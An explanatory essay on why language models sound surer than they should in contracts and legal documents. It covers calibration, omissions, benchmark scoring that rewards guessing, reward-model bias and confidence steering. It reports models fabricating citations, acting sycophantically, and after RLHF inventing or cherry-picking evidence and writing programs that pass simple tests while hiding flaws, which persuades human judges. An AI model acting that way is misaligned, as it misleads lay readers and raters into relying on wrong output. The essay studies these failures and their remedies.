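# Overconfident language models and the errors people miss in legal, contract and planning documents

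## What does it mean for a document to sound surer than it should?

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting, a piece at a time, what is likely to come next. People use them to write contracts, legal arguments and planning documents, often without training in law or planning. The documents tend to read as though a professional wrote them, whether or not the content is right.

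In an invented example, a tenant is about to sign a lease for a flat, and the landlord wants a written right to inspect it. The tenant asks a chatbot for a clause and gets this: "The Landlord may enter the Premises at all reasonable times for the purposes of inspection and repair, and the Tenant shall afford such access without delay." The law where she lives requires 24 hours' written notice before a landlord enters, but the clause has no notice period. It reads like every other clause in the lease, so she signs. Some months later, the landlord lets himself in on a Sunday morning and points to the wording.

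She may still have a right to notice, because statutes can imply or prescribe contract terms, as Mik points out in *Contractual Deepfakes* (2026), an article on machine-written contracts. But she would have to know about the statute, and nothing in the lease would lead her to look for one. The signature matters because, as Mik also explains, English contract law generally holds people to the documents they sign, whether or not they read them and regardless of who or what wrote them.

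The tenant is a lay reader, someone who uses a document without training in the profession it comes from. The missing notice period is an omission, something the document needs but does not have. If the clause had cited a statute that does not exist, that would have been a commission error, something false or harmful in the document. The tenant also overrelied on the chatbot when she signed, because overreliance means accepting model output that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling, so a tenant who distrusts chatbots but signs because the landlord is waiting has also overrelied.

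### Three things called confidence

Suppose she had also asked the chatbot how sure it was that the clause was sound, and it had answered "95%". People use the word "confidence" for that number, for a probability inside the model, and for how sure the prose sounds, and these three may not match.

A language model computes internal probabilities whether or not anyone asks how confident it is. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, these probabilities can be used to measure confidence. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) took the probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D, rescaled them to add up to one, and treated the largest as the model's confidence in its answer. A lease clause has no fixed set of answers to compare in this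 way. Researchers can average the probabilities of all the tokens in a passage, but Terranova and colleagues describe that average as a signal of fluency. The phrase "at all reasonable times" would score well because it is common in leases, but that score doesn't show whether a notice period should follow.

The 95% is stated confidence, the certainty a model expresses in words or as a number. The model generates it as text, just as it generated the clause, and it need not match the model's internal probabilities. For example, models tend to give multiples of five, which *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to imitation of how people round. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that confidence expressed in language may reflect a learned style of communication rather than the model's actual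 state.

Tone is how definite the prose sounds. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this linguistic assertiveness and distinguishes it from any certainty the model has internally. Researchers usually measure it by having a second model score a text from 0 (hesitant) to 1 (no room for doubt). *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reports such scores for several models on tasks of very different difficulty. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.67 on legal reasoning tasks, where it got 76% of answers right, and 0.68 on expert-level questions, where it got 6% right. The score of the larger QwQ-32B fell slightly between the same two sets, from 0.62 to 0.55, while its accuracy fell from 82% to 11%. The assertiveness scores come from the working text a model writes before its answer, so they are only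 indirect evidence about finished documents.

Hedges don't convey a precise level of confidence either, because readers interpret them loosely. Terranova and colleagues showed crowdworkers answers with wordings that ranged from very doubtful to very sure, and asked for the lowest and highest confidence each wording could convey. For a typical English phrase, the two bounds were about 23 percentage points apart. Models also use hedges inconsistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that the same marker accompanied quite different levels of internal confidence from one set of questions to the next.

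### Why the tone of a contract tells a reader so little

Lawyers conventionally write contracts and court submissions without hedges because of what these documents are for. A contract clause creates a duty rather than reporting a fact its author could be more or less sure of, and wording such as "the tenant should probably give a month's notice" would lead to a dispute. A brief argues one side's case. Lawyers put any doubts in a covering letter or a margin note on the draft and leave them out of the final document.

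This limits what anyone can learn from the tone. By the ordinary rule for updating probabilities,

odds that the document is sound, given an assured tone = prior odds × (share of sound documents with that tone ÷ share of faulty documents with that tone).

Suppose 98% of good contracts are written in a confident tone, and so are 97% of faulty ones. The ratio of the two is about 1.01, so a reader learns almost nothing from the tone about whether a contract is good. Polished writing used to be some indirect evidence of quality, because the writer had probably studied law or paid someone who had. Readers can't infer that once a chatbot can produce the same style for free.

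Models acquire the style in training. A base model first learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant using example answers and ratings. Most of the contracts in that text are presumably finished ones, with their drafters' doubts already removed. Mik expects that more training on contracts would make the output look even more authoritative, "especially to non-lawyers", without fitting it any better to the deal at hand. The prediction about fit relies on Mik's view that models cannot reason about law, which has not held up well, but the prediction about appearance does not depend on that view. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the same effect on readers, who mistake polish for reliability when citations, tidy structure and assertive phrasing make a model sound like an expert.

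A document sounds surer than it should when the way it is written leads readers to think it is more reliable than it is. Adding "may" and "perhaps" would not necessarily fix that. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, point out that a lawyer can press a losing argument in good faith, provided the text states current law accurately, marks a proposed change in the law as argument, and discloses opposing authorities. By their standard, a text fails when it presents an analogy or a dissenting opinion as settled law.

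### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the statements it makes with 80% confidence are true, and the same holds at every other level. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. Over a set of questions, overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, which is negative when the model is right more often than its confidence implies. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, models stated 88% confidence on average, but on questions that allowed a 20-year margin of error, they stated 80.5% and were right 92% of the time.

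The usual summary measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts statements into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the statements:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of statements in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. For example, a model might make 100 statements about tenancy law, 60 at 95% confidence and 40 at 60% confidence.

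| Stated confidence | Statements | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 | 0.4 |

The error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. All of it comes from the model's most confident statements, which a reader has the least reason to check.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't help a reader find errors. If the model had given all 100 statements 69% confidence, its ECE would be zero, because 69 of them are right, but the scores would not help a reader find the 31 wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that calibration does not guarantee discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. One measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right statement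 has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. That chance is 0.58 for the model in the table and 0.50 for the model that always answers 69%, so the model in the table is slightly more useful for deciding what to check, despite its worse ECE.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that the choice of bins also affects the ECE. If 36 of the 40 less confident statements in the example were right, the model would be underconfident by 30 points in that group and overconfident by 20 in the other. The ECE would be 0.24 with two bins but zero with one, because average confidence and accuracy across all the statements would both be 81%.

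Some models' high confidence is justified on some tasks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in mathematical proofs and found most of them badly overconfident, but at their highest confidence level GPT-5.2's calibration error was only 0.008 and Claude 4.5 Opus's was 0.05. Calibration is easier to measure on proof gaps, which have checkable answers, than on a contract, which isn't already divided into statements that someone can mark right or wrong. For legal text, Taranukhin and Shwartz propose using the "consequential legal claim", a statement whose truth or falsity would plausibly change what the user does about a deadline, a right, a duty or a remedy. This makes it possible to score advice and argument, but it doesn't detect the notice period missing in the tenant's case. An omission is not a statement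 and has no confidence attached to it, so a model could be perfectly calibrated on every sentence it wrote for her and still leave the notice period out.

### Kinds of error, from easiest to hardest to check

Errors differ in how often they occur, which has to be measured, and in what a reader needs in order to catch them. The first kind is the fabricated authority, a case, statute, quotation or policy that a model cites but that does not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers filed at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions about such filings. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal AI systems, gives the example of a model citing Article 1300 of a civil code that has only 1,260 articles. A search usually exposes a fabricated authority, but failing to find a case doesn't prove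 that it was invented. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) report that 132 genuine citations in their test material returned no result in CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions.

A real authority that the model misdescribes is harder to catch, because the reader has to open the source and understand it. Taranukhin and Shwartz imagine someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). The rule exists, concerns civil appeals, and does set a 30-day limit, but its next paragraph gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who believed the answer might give up on day 35 with 25 days left. Other errors are hard to catch because the source is hard to access. In tests by Liu and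 colleagues, automatic checkers did worst on wrong page numbers, largely because many page numbers appear only in paid databases.

Outdated law is even harder to catch, because the source exists and the description of it may be accurate, but a later document has changed the law. Mik gives the example of English law on liquidated damages, the sums a contract fixes in advance for a breach. The Supreme Court restated that law in 2015, but a model's training text includes a century of clauses drafted under the earlier leading case, from 1914. Unless the model looks up the current law, it may follow the older pattern, which is more common in that text. A lay reader who checks may also miss the change because, as Liu and colleagues note, CourtListener does not show whether a precedent is still good law.

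Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* lists the categories Charlotin uses for court filings, which correspond to three kinds of error: invented cases, misquoted or misrepresented cases, and cases that later courts have overturned. Contracts can contain two further kinds of error that involve no citation, so the reader has nothing to look up.

Unenforceable wording can make a document sound surer than it should. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026), which examined clauses written by several models, gives the example "User waives all legal claims permanently." The absolute wording is the defect, because a waiver this broad gives a court reason to disregard it. To see this, a reader has to know the legal limits on waivers. English consumer law, for instance, requires terms to be fair, and Mik observes that a fair term need not contain the word "fair".

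The other is omission, which readers can notice only if they know what ought to be there. The same study of model-written clauses found termination clauses with no cure period, the time a party gets to fix a breach before the other side can end the contract. Lawyers leave things out too. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) cites *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, an American dispute from before language models existed, in which a contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages (losses that follow indirectly from a breach). The resulting liability was $14.5 million, more than twenty times the fee under the contract. Models that check documents are also weak at spotting omissions, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes.

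Much of the difficulty seems to be noticing that something is missing. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, masked a term the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to predict it. Lay people recovered the term about half the time, twice the rate of chance, and law students and lawyers did only marginally better. Language models recovered it nearly nine times in ten. Everyone in that experiment knew where the gap was, but the tenant did not. The rest of each contract also carried traces of the masked term because the parties had bargained over it, whereas a statutory notice period that neither party discussed may leave no trace in the lease.

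## Why does training reward a confident guess?

The tenant's chatbot produced a clean clause when it could have answered that it did not know what notice the law requires where she lives. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain this kind of behaviour by what training rewards. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They argue that pretraining, the stage in which a base model learns to predict text, leads to some false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. They say post-training could then teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers judge their models largely by test scores that give no credit for doing so.

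### Writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them

The first half rests on a comparison between two tasks. Take all the plausible texts a model might write, and divide them into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. The model's error rate is the total probability it gives to texts in $E$. Now set up a sorting task in which half the items are valid texts drawn from the same source as the training data and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do the sorting: count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and as invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

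$$\text{error rate in writing} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate in sorting} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The fraction $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model writes texts above the threshold and how often those texts occur in the source.

The factor of two comes from the make-up of the sorting task. Half of the items are errors, spread evenly, so each error accounts for $1/(2|E|)$ of the items. The model mistakes an error for a valid text only if it gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice its share of the items. It can also reject a valid text because the text's probability is too low. A calibrated model writes low-probability texts about as often as they occur in the source, but the valid ones among them have a total probability of at most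 $|V|/|E|$, so the remaining probability must fall on errors.

Suppose, for example, that the only possible texts are 365 statements of one person's date of birth, and the model has no information about the date, so it gives each one a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364, which is slightly higher, so the model rejects every date. It correctly rejects the 364 wrong dates but also rejects the true one, which makes up half the sorting task, so its sorting error is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The formula gives a minimum writing error of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

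A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors. It would also be badly miscalibrated, because the source rarely contains that sentence, and pretraining works against such miscalibration. If a model gave the texts above the threshold too much total probability, scaling down all their probabilities by the same factor would reduce the loss, which training minimises. Base models therefore tend to be fairly well calibrated, though post-training often undoes this. The theorem doesn't imply that a finished assistant must hallucinate, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, stresses that models can decline to answer.

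### Facts that appear only once

How much error this implies depends on how hard the sorting is. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to recognise a misspelt word it has never seen, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues tie the error rate to the singleton rate, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data. They borrow the idea from Alan Turing, who estimated the chance that the next observation would be new from the share of past observations that had occurred exactly once. If a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text appear only once, roughly a fifth of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the text never gave.

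With at least 99% probability, the error rate is no lower than

$$\text{singleton rate} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min|E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\min|E_c|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has. For birthdays that number is 364. With a singleton rate of 20%, perfect calibration and 100 million examples, the minimum error rate is 18.0%. With a million examples it is only 7.7%, so the usual summary, that 20% one-offs mean at least 20% hallucinations, holds only for very large collections. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely bear out the relationship between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

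The result explains some errors in legal and planning documents better than others. Kalai and colleagues mention that town meeting notes contain one-off facts, and a condition attached to a single planning permission is probably the same sort of fact. Leading cases are different, because thousands of documents repeat them. Books and articles also tend to appear many times in training text, yet models have often invented references to them. Kalai and colleagues concede this and suggest that it happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Fabricated case citations look like the same problem. Mistakes in the training text also lead to errors, and clauses drafted under superseded law have much the same effect.

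### Right-or-wrong scoring favours the guesser

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore score higher on average than one that says when it doesn't know, even if its guesses are unlikely to be right.

Two models might take a test of 100 questions with four options each. Both know the same 60 answers and have no idea about the other 40. The first declines to answer those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses at random, gets about 10 of them right and 30 wrong, and scores about 70. A developer who chooses by score would release the second model, even though it made about 30 errors and the first made none.

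Real models show a similar pattern. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, had the higher accuracy, with 20.6% right, 76.8% wrong and 2.6% declined. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. When the questions came with an instruction to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had been declining some questions it could answer.

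In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues checked the scoring of ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade answers to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an answer that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4 and a fair answer with factual errors scores 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" may still score below a partly false reply.

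### What a penalty changes

The remedy they propose is an old one from school examinations, with one addition. A wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and the question itself states these rules. For a model whose chance of being right is $p$, the expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. The table gives this expected score for three levels of confidence.

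| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at a threshold of 0.75 as 2. At that threshold, a model that is 80% sure should answer and one that is 60% sure should decline. In the imaginary test of 100 questions, a one-point penalty for each wrong answer cuts the guesser's score from 70 to 40 and leaves the cautious model's at 60.

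Stating the scoring rules in the question matters because no single penalty for a wrong answer suits every use. A wrong guess at an acronym does little harm, whereas a wrong load limit for a lift could kill someone. If a test hides its penalty, the model can't adjust how readily it guesses to match.

Kalai and colleagues tried the scheme on four leading models in February 2026. They compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers under a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. The scores below are averages over the SimpleQA questions. The last two columns come from runs in which the question offered half a point for declining and nothing for a wrong answer. This gives a model the same incentive to decline as a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, and the table shows the scores converted to that penalty scale.

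| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with penalty | Score with penalty and safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors in every model, but it made their plain accuracy scores worse. The improvement shows up when declining scores better than a wrong answer. The models declined more often as the credit for declining rose, but not nearly often enough. When that credit was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 for a wrong answer, all four models had negative scores without the safeguard, so a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher.

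This experiment is good evidence that accuracy tables discourage developers from adopting a safeguard that works. It compared scores without training any model, so it did not test the plausible further claim that a developer who switched to penalties would end up with a better-calibrated model.

### Have the tests and the models changed?

*I-CALM* (2026), a paper on rewarding models for declining to answer, describes abstention as a capability that now has its own metrics and benchmarks, and lists several methods for training it. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports the risk of error together with coverage, the share of questions a model attempts, so that a cautious model doesn't automatically look worse. Kalai and colleagues point to Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. But they doubt that specialist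 tests will achieve much while the best-known leaderboards still count only right answers.

Not all models have become more cautious. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it had the highest accuracy yet recorded on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, at 57%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it failed to get right, was 86%, according to the website Live in the Future. GPT-5.5 therefore gave a false answer to about 37 questions in every 100 and declined or only partly answered about 6. GPT-5-mini's results show that a developer can produce a model that declines far more often, though with somewhat lower accuracy.

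Access to a search engine reduces errors but doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than declining to answer when the search finds nothing useful. A more serious problem, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that people rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. The tenant would not have known to ask for a clause only if the chatbot was 90% sure of it. Kalai and colleagues also admit that sorting answers into right, wrong and declined ignores hedged replies.

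A model that is unsure of an answer can decline the question. But if it is unsure of the notice period in a lease and leaves it out, the lease still reads smoothly and the omission is easy to miss. Penalties for wrong statements could even encourage such omissions. When drafting a document, the model would have to flag what it left out, such as with a blank marked for a lawyer or a note alongside the draft, and the scoring would have to reward it for doing so.

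### Reward models and the sound of certainty

Benchmarks influence which models developers build and release, but post-training acts on the model more directly, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same request and choose one. A reward model learns from many such choices to score preferred answers higher, and developers then train the assistant to give answers that score well. If raters can't tell which of two clauses is legally sound, their choices can only teach the reward model which one looks sound. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models therefore encourage detailed fabrication in the same way as right-or-wrong tests.

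In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor answers that state high confidence. They used RewardBench, a collection of requests that each come with a better and a worse answer. To each answer they added a line stating a confidence out of 10, drawn at random from 7 to 10 for "high" and from 0 to 3 for "low". They then scored the answers with a standard reward model and with an assistant trained directly on preference pairs, which can also serve as a reward model. When two answers were identical apart from the confidence line, both models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad. When the worse answer had the high confidence number and the better answer had the low one, the models scored the worse answer higher much more often than they had without the numbers.

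Since the numbers were random, they held no information about quality, so the higher scores were pure bias. Leng and colleagues also compared two assistants with their versions from before preference training, using multiple-choice common-sense questions. The earlier versions gave a spread of confidence scores, while the later ones mostly gave scores near the top of the scale.

The experiment used small open models, and a line reading "Confidence: 9" differs from an assertive tone in a lease. The bias is probably related to the general lack of stated confidence scores in the training data, which means a reward model never learns what they should mean. The model may be responding to a general association between confidence and approval. If so, assertive prose would also score higher, but this experiment did not vary the prose.

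Leng and colleagues found that developers can reduce the bias. One of their methods retrains the reward model on examples in which a good answer scores higher with high confidence and a bad one scores higher with low confidence. With Llama3-8B, on a set of school mathematics problems, this cut the expected calibration error by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary training and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. Their other method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores:

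$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the answer without its confidence line, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 0.4. An answer that scores 1.0 and states 90% confidence gets 1.48. An answer that scores −0.2 gets −0.68 if it states 90% confidence but 0.16 if it states 20%, so a weak answer now scores higher when it states low confidence. But the adjustment doesn't correct the reward model's quality scores. If that model gives an above-average score to a lease that lacks a notice period, the formula will reward the assistant for stating high confidence in it.

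Raters also like agreement, which adds to the problem. Models can be sycophantic, meaning they tell people what they want to hear, and a rater who holds a mistaken belief may well prefer the answer that confirms it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because they were assertive, sycophantic or long. They also describe a 2023 experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which a model trained to give helpful answers became more sycophantic. In a legal document, an answer can easily be both agreeable and confident. A landlord who asks for a clause confirming a right to enter at any time will tend to prefer a firm draft over one that starts by disputing that right, and a reward model trained on such preferences would score the firm draft higher.

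### Does this make wrong answers more persuasive?

Wen and colleagues measured the effect on people. In a reading task, a model chose one of two possible answers to a question about a passage and argued for it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. The judges saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more when they judged correctly.

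The training made the models more convincing but barely more accurate. Approval rose by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points on the reading task, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on programming. On questions that both versions of the model got wrong, the false acceptance rate for the reading task rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one. For programming, it rose by 18.3 points. The trained models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence from the passage, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read.

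In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) describe what they consider major bugs in the original study's code. During training on the reading task, the code cut each passage to under 500 tokens, and in nearly nine cases out of ten the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so it could only reward a persuasive argument.

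They then reran the reading task with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer model that could fit the longer text and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70% during training, compared with about chance in the original setup. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the part with human judges or rerun the programming task, where they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut short.

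Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the passage out deliberately, to simulate human raters who have no time to read a long source, and that many developers without large computing budgets also shorten their texts. But they mentioned neither feature in their paper and presented the training as a standard pipeline. The corrected run is a good reason not to treat the 24-point rise as typical of post-training. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

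The human judgments don't depend on this dispute. People read those arguments with the passage in front of them, and within three minutes they accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers, even from the models that had not yet been through RLHF. The programming result also stands for now, though there are doubts about its size. In the faulty setup, the reward model never saw the passage. A rater who compares two lease clauses without looking up the statute is in the same position, and can only reward the clause that reads better. The corrected run suggests that the same kind of training can make a model more accurate when raters do check the law.

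## Does the model hold a better estimate than the one it states?

The tenant's chatbot stated 95% confidence in its clause. If training favours confident answers, that figure could be wrong because post-training destroyed the model's information about its own accuracy, or because it left that information intact and changed only the confidence the model states. In the second case, a developer or even a user might be able to recover the better estimate.

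### What post-training does to calibration

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models before and after post-training. The models were a smaller and a larger version each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with 4 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Earlier researchers had tested assistants only in the chat format, which uses hidden markers to separate the user's words from the assistant's, so the format itself might have caused the poor calibration. To check this, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested each base model on plain text, and each assistant both on plain text and in the chat format.

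The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, and the probabilities a model gave the four answer letters served as its confidence. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error by 13.1 points. The chat format added 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of calibration error. Post-training therefore caused most of the increase in calibration error, though the amount varied a lot between models. From base model to assistant in the chat format, the error rose from 5.7 to 10.9 points for the largest Llama and from 6.2 to 42.1 points for the smallest Gemma.

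Chatbot users don't see those probabilities, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models directly for their confidence. In one version, they asked whether an answer was correct and measured the probability the model gave to the word "true". In the others, they asked for a percentage or a choice on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". Each model rated all four answer options in turn. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points, averaged over the six models.

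| Measure of confidence | Base model | Assistant, plain text | Assistant, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| Probability of "true" | 9.6 | 27.2 | 28.8 |
| Stated percentage | 39.3 | 54.8 | 60.8 |
| Stated in words | 34.0 | 45.3 | 50.1 |

The assistants did worse than the base models on every measure. But the base models' probabilities were well calibrated, while the percentages they stated were already poor. The first row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because the probabilities of the four letters must add up to 100%, which isn't required of separate ratings. In the chat format, the assistants' ratings of four options added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the measure, even though only one option could be right.

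### The same answer, from the model or from the user

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that overconfidence depends partly on whose answer the model is rating. They showed each assistant a question and an answer, with the answer either in the assistant's own turn or in the user's message. The assistants rated the same answer higher when it appeared as their own. On MMLU, the average gap was 15.8 points when confidence was measured by the probability of "true", 18.1 when it was given as a percentage and 26.8 when it was given in words. The gap was 7.5 to 19.6 points on school mathematics, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without listed options. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model they tested, showed gaps of 7.6 to 22.2 points.

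Sycophancy would predict the opposite, since a model that flatters its user should rate the user's answer higher. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect "ownership bias" and suggest that the model treats having produced an answer as evidence for it. On the multiple-choice test, though, the researchers put every option in the assistant's turn, so the assistants hadn't chosen most of the answers they were rating as their own. One version of the percentage question also used "your answer" where the other used "the answer".

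The remedy is to give the model its answer back as though the user had written it, then ask for a confidence rating. The tenant could do this by pasting the clause into a new conversation. It needs no retraining, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that it makes calibration nearly as good as that of the base models, and sometimes better. However, three-quarters of the options on the multiple-choice test were wrong, so some of the improvement there comes simply from lowering the ratings. Their plots also show little difference between the ratings of right and wrong answers, so the remedy may not help much in deciding which statements to check. The test also doesn't show whether the remedy helps a model find faults in a whole draft.

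### Reading confidence from inside a model

Other researchers have looked for the better estimate in the model's internal processing. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A "direction" is a set of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a single score.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used this method on three model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had a model answer each question 50 times and recorded the share of its answers that were correct. They then fitted weights so that the score, taken before the model began its answer, predicted that share. In one base model, the scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80, although nobody had asked the model about its confidence. A second set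 of weights predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem.

The two directions were nearly unrelated. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Shifting the activations along one direction therefore leaves the other score almost unchanged. The result depends partly on the method. When Miao and Ungar instead defined each direction as the difference between average activations in high and low cases, the similarity reached 0.26. It fell to −0.63 when the model had to state its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply, which is a reason to ask for the confidence and the solution separately.

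A direction that predicts stated confidence might play no part in producing it, so researchers change the activations and measure the effect on stated confidence. Miao and Ungar took the difference between a model's average activations when it stated high and low confidence about the same question, and added multiples of that difference while the model was generating its reply. On mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's stated confidence averaged 65% without this change. Pushing the activations one way raised the average to 99%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 23%. Directions found in base models also changed the stated confidence of the corresponding assistants, so post-training had not erased them.

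Miao and Ungar then combined the two findings by reading the model's internal accuracy estimate for each question and steering its stated confidence to match. On mathematics problems, the calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. They conclude that overconfidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". The method requires access to the model's activations and a set of questions with known answers. A developer who had both could instead show users the internal estimate.

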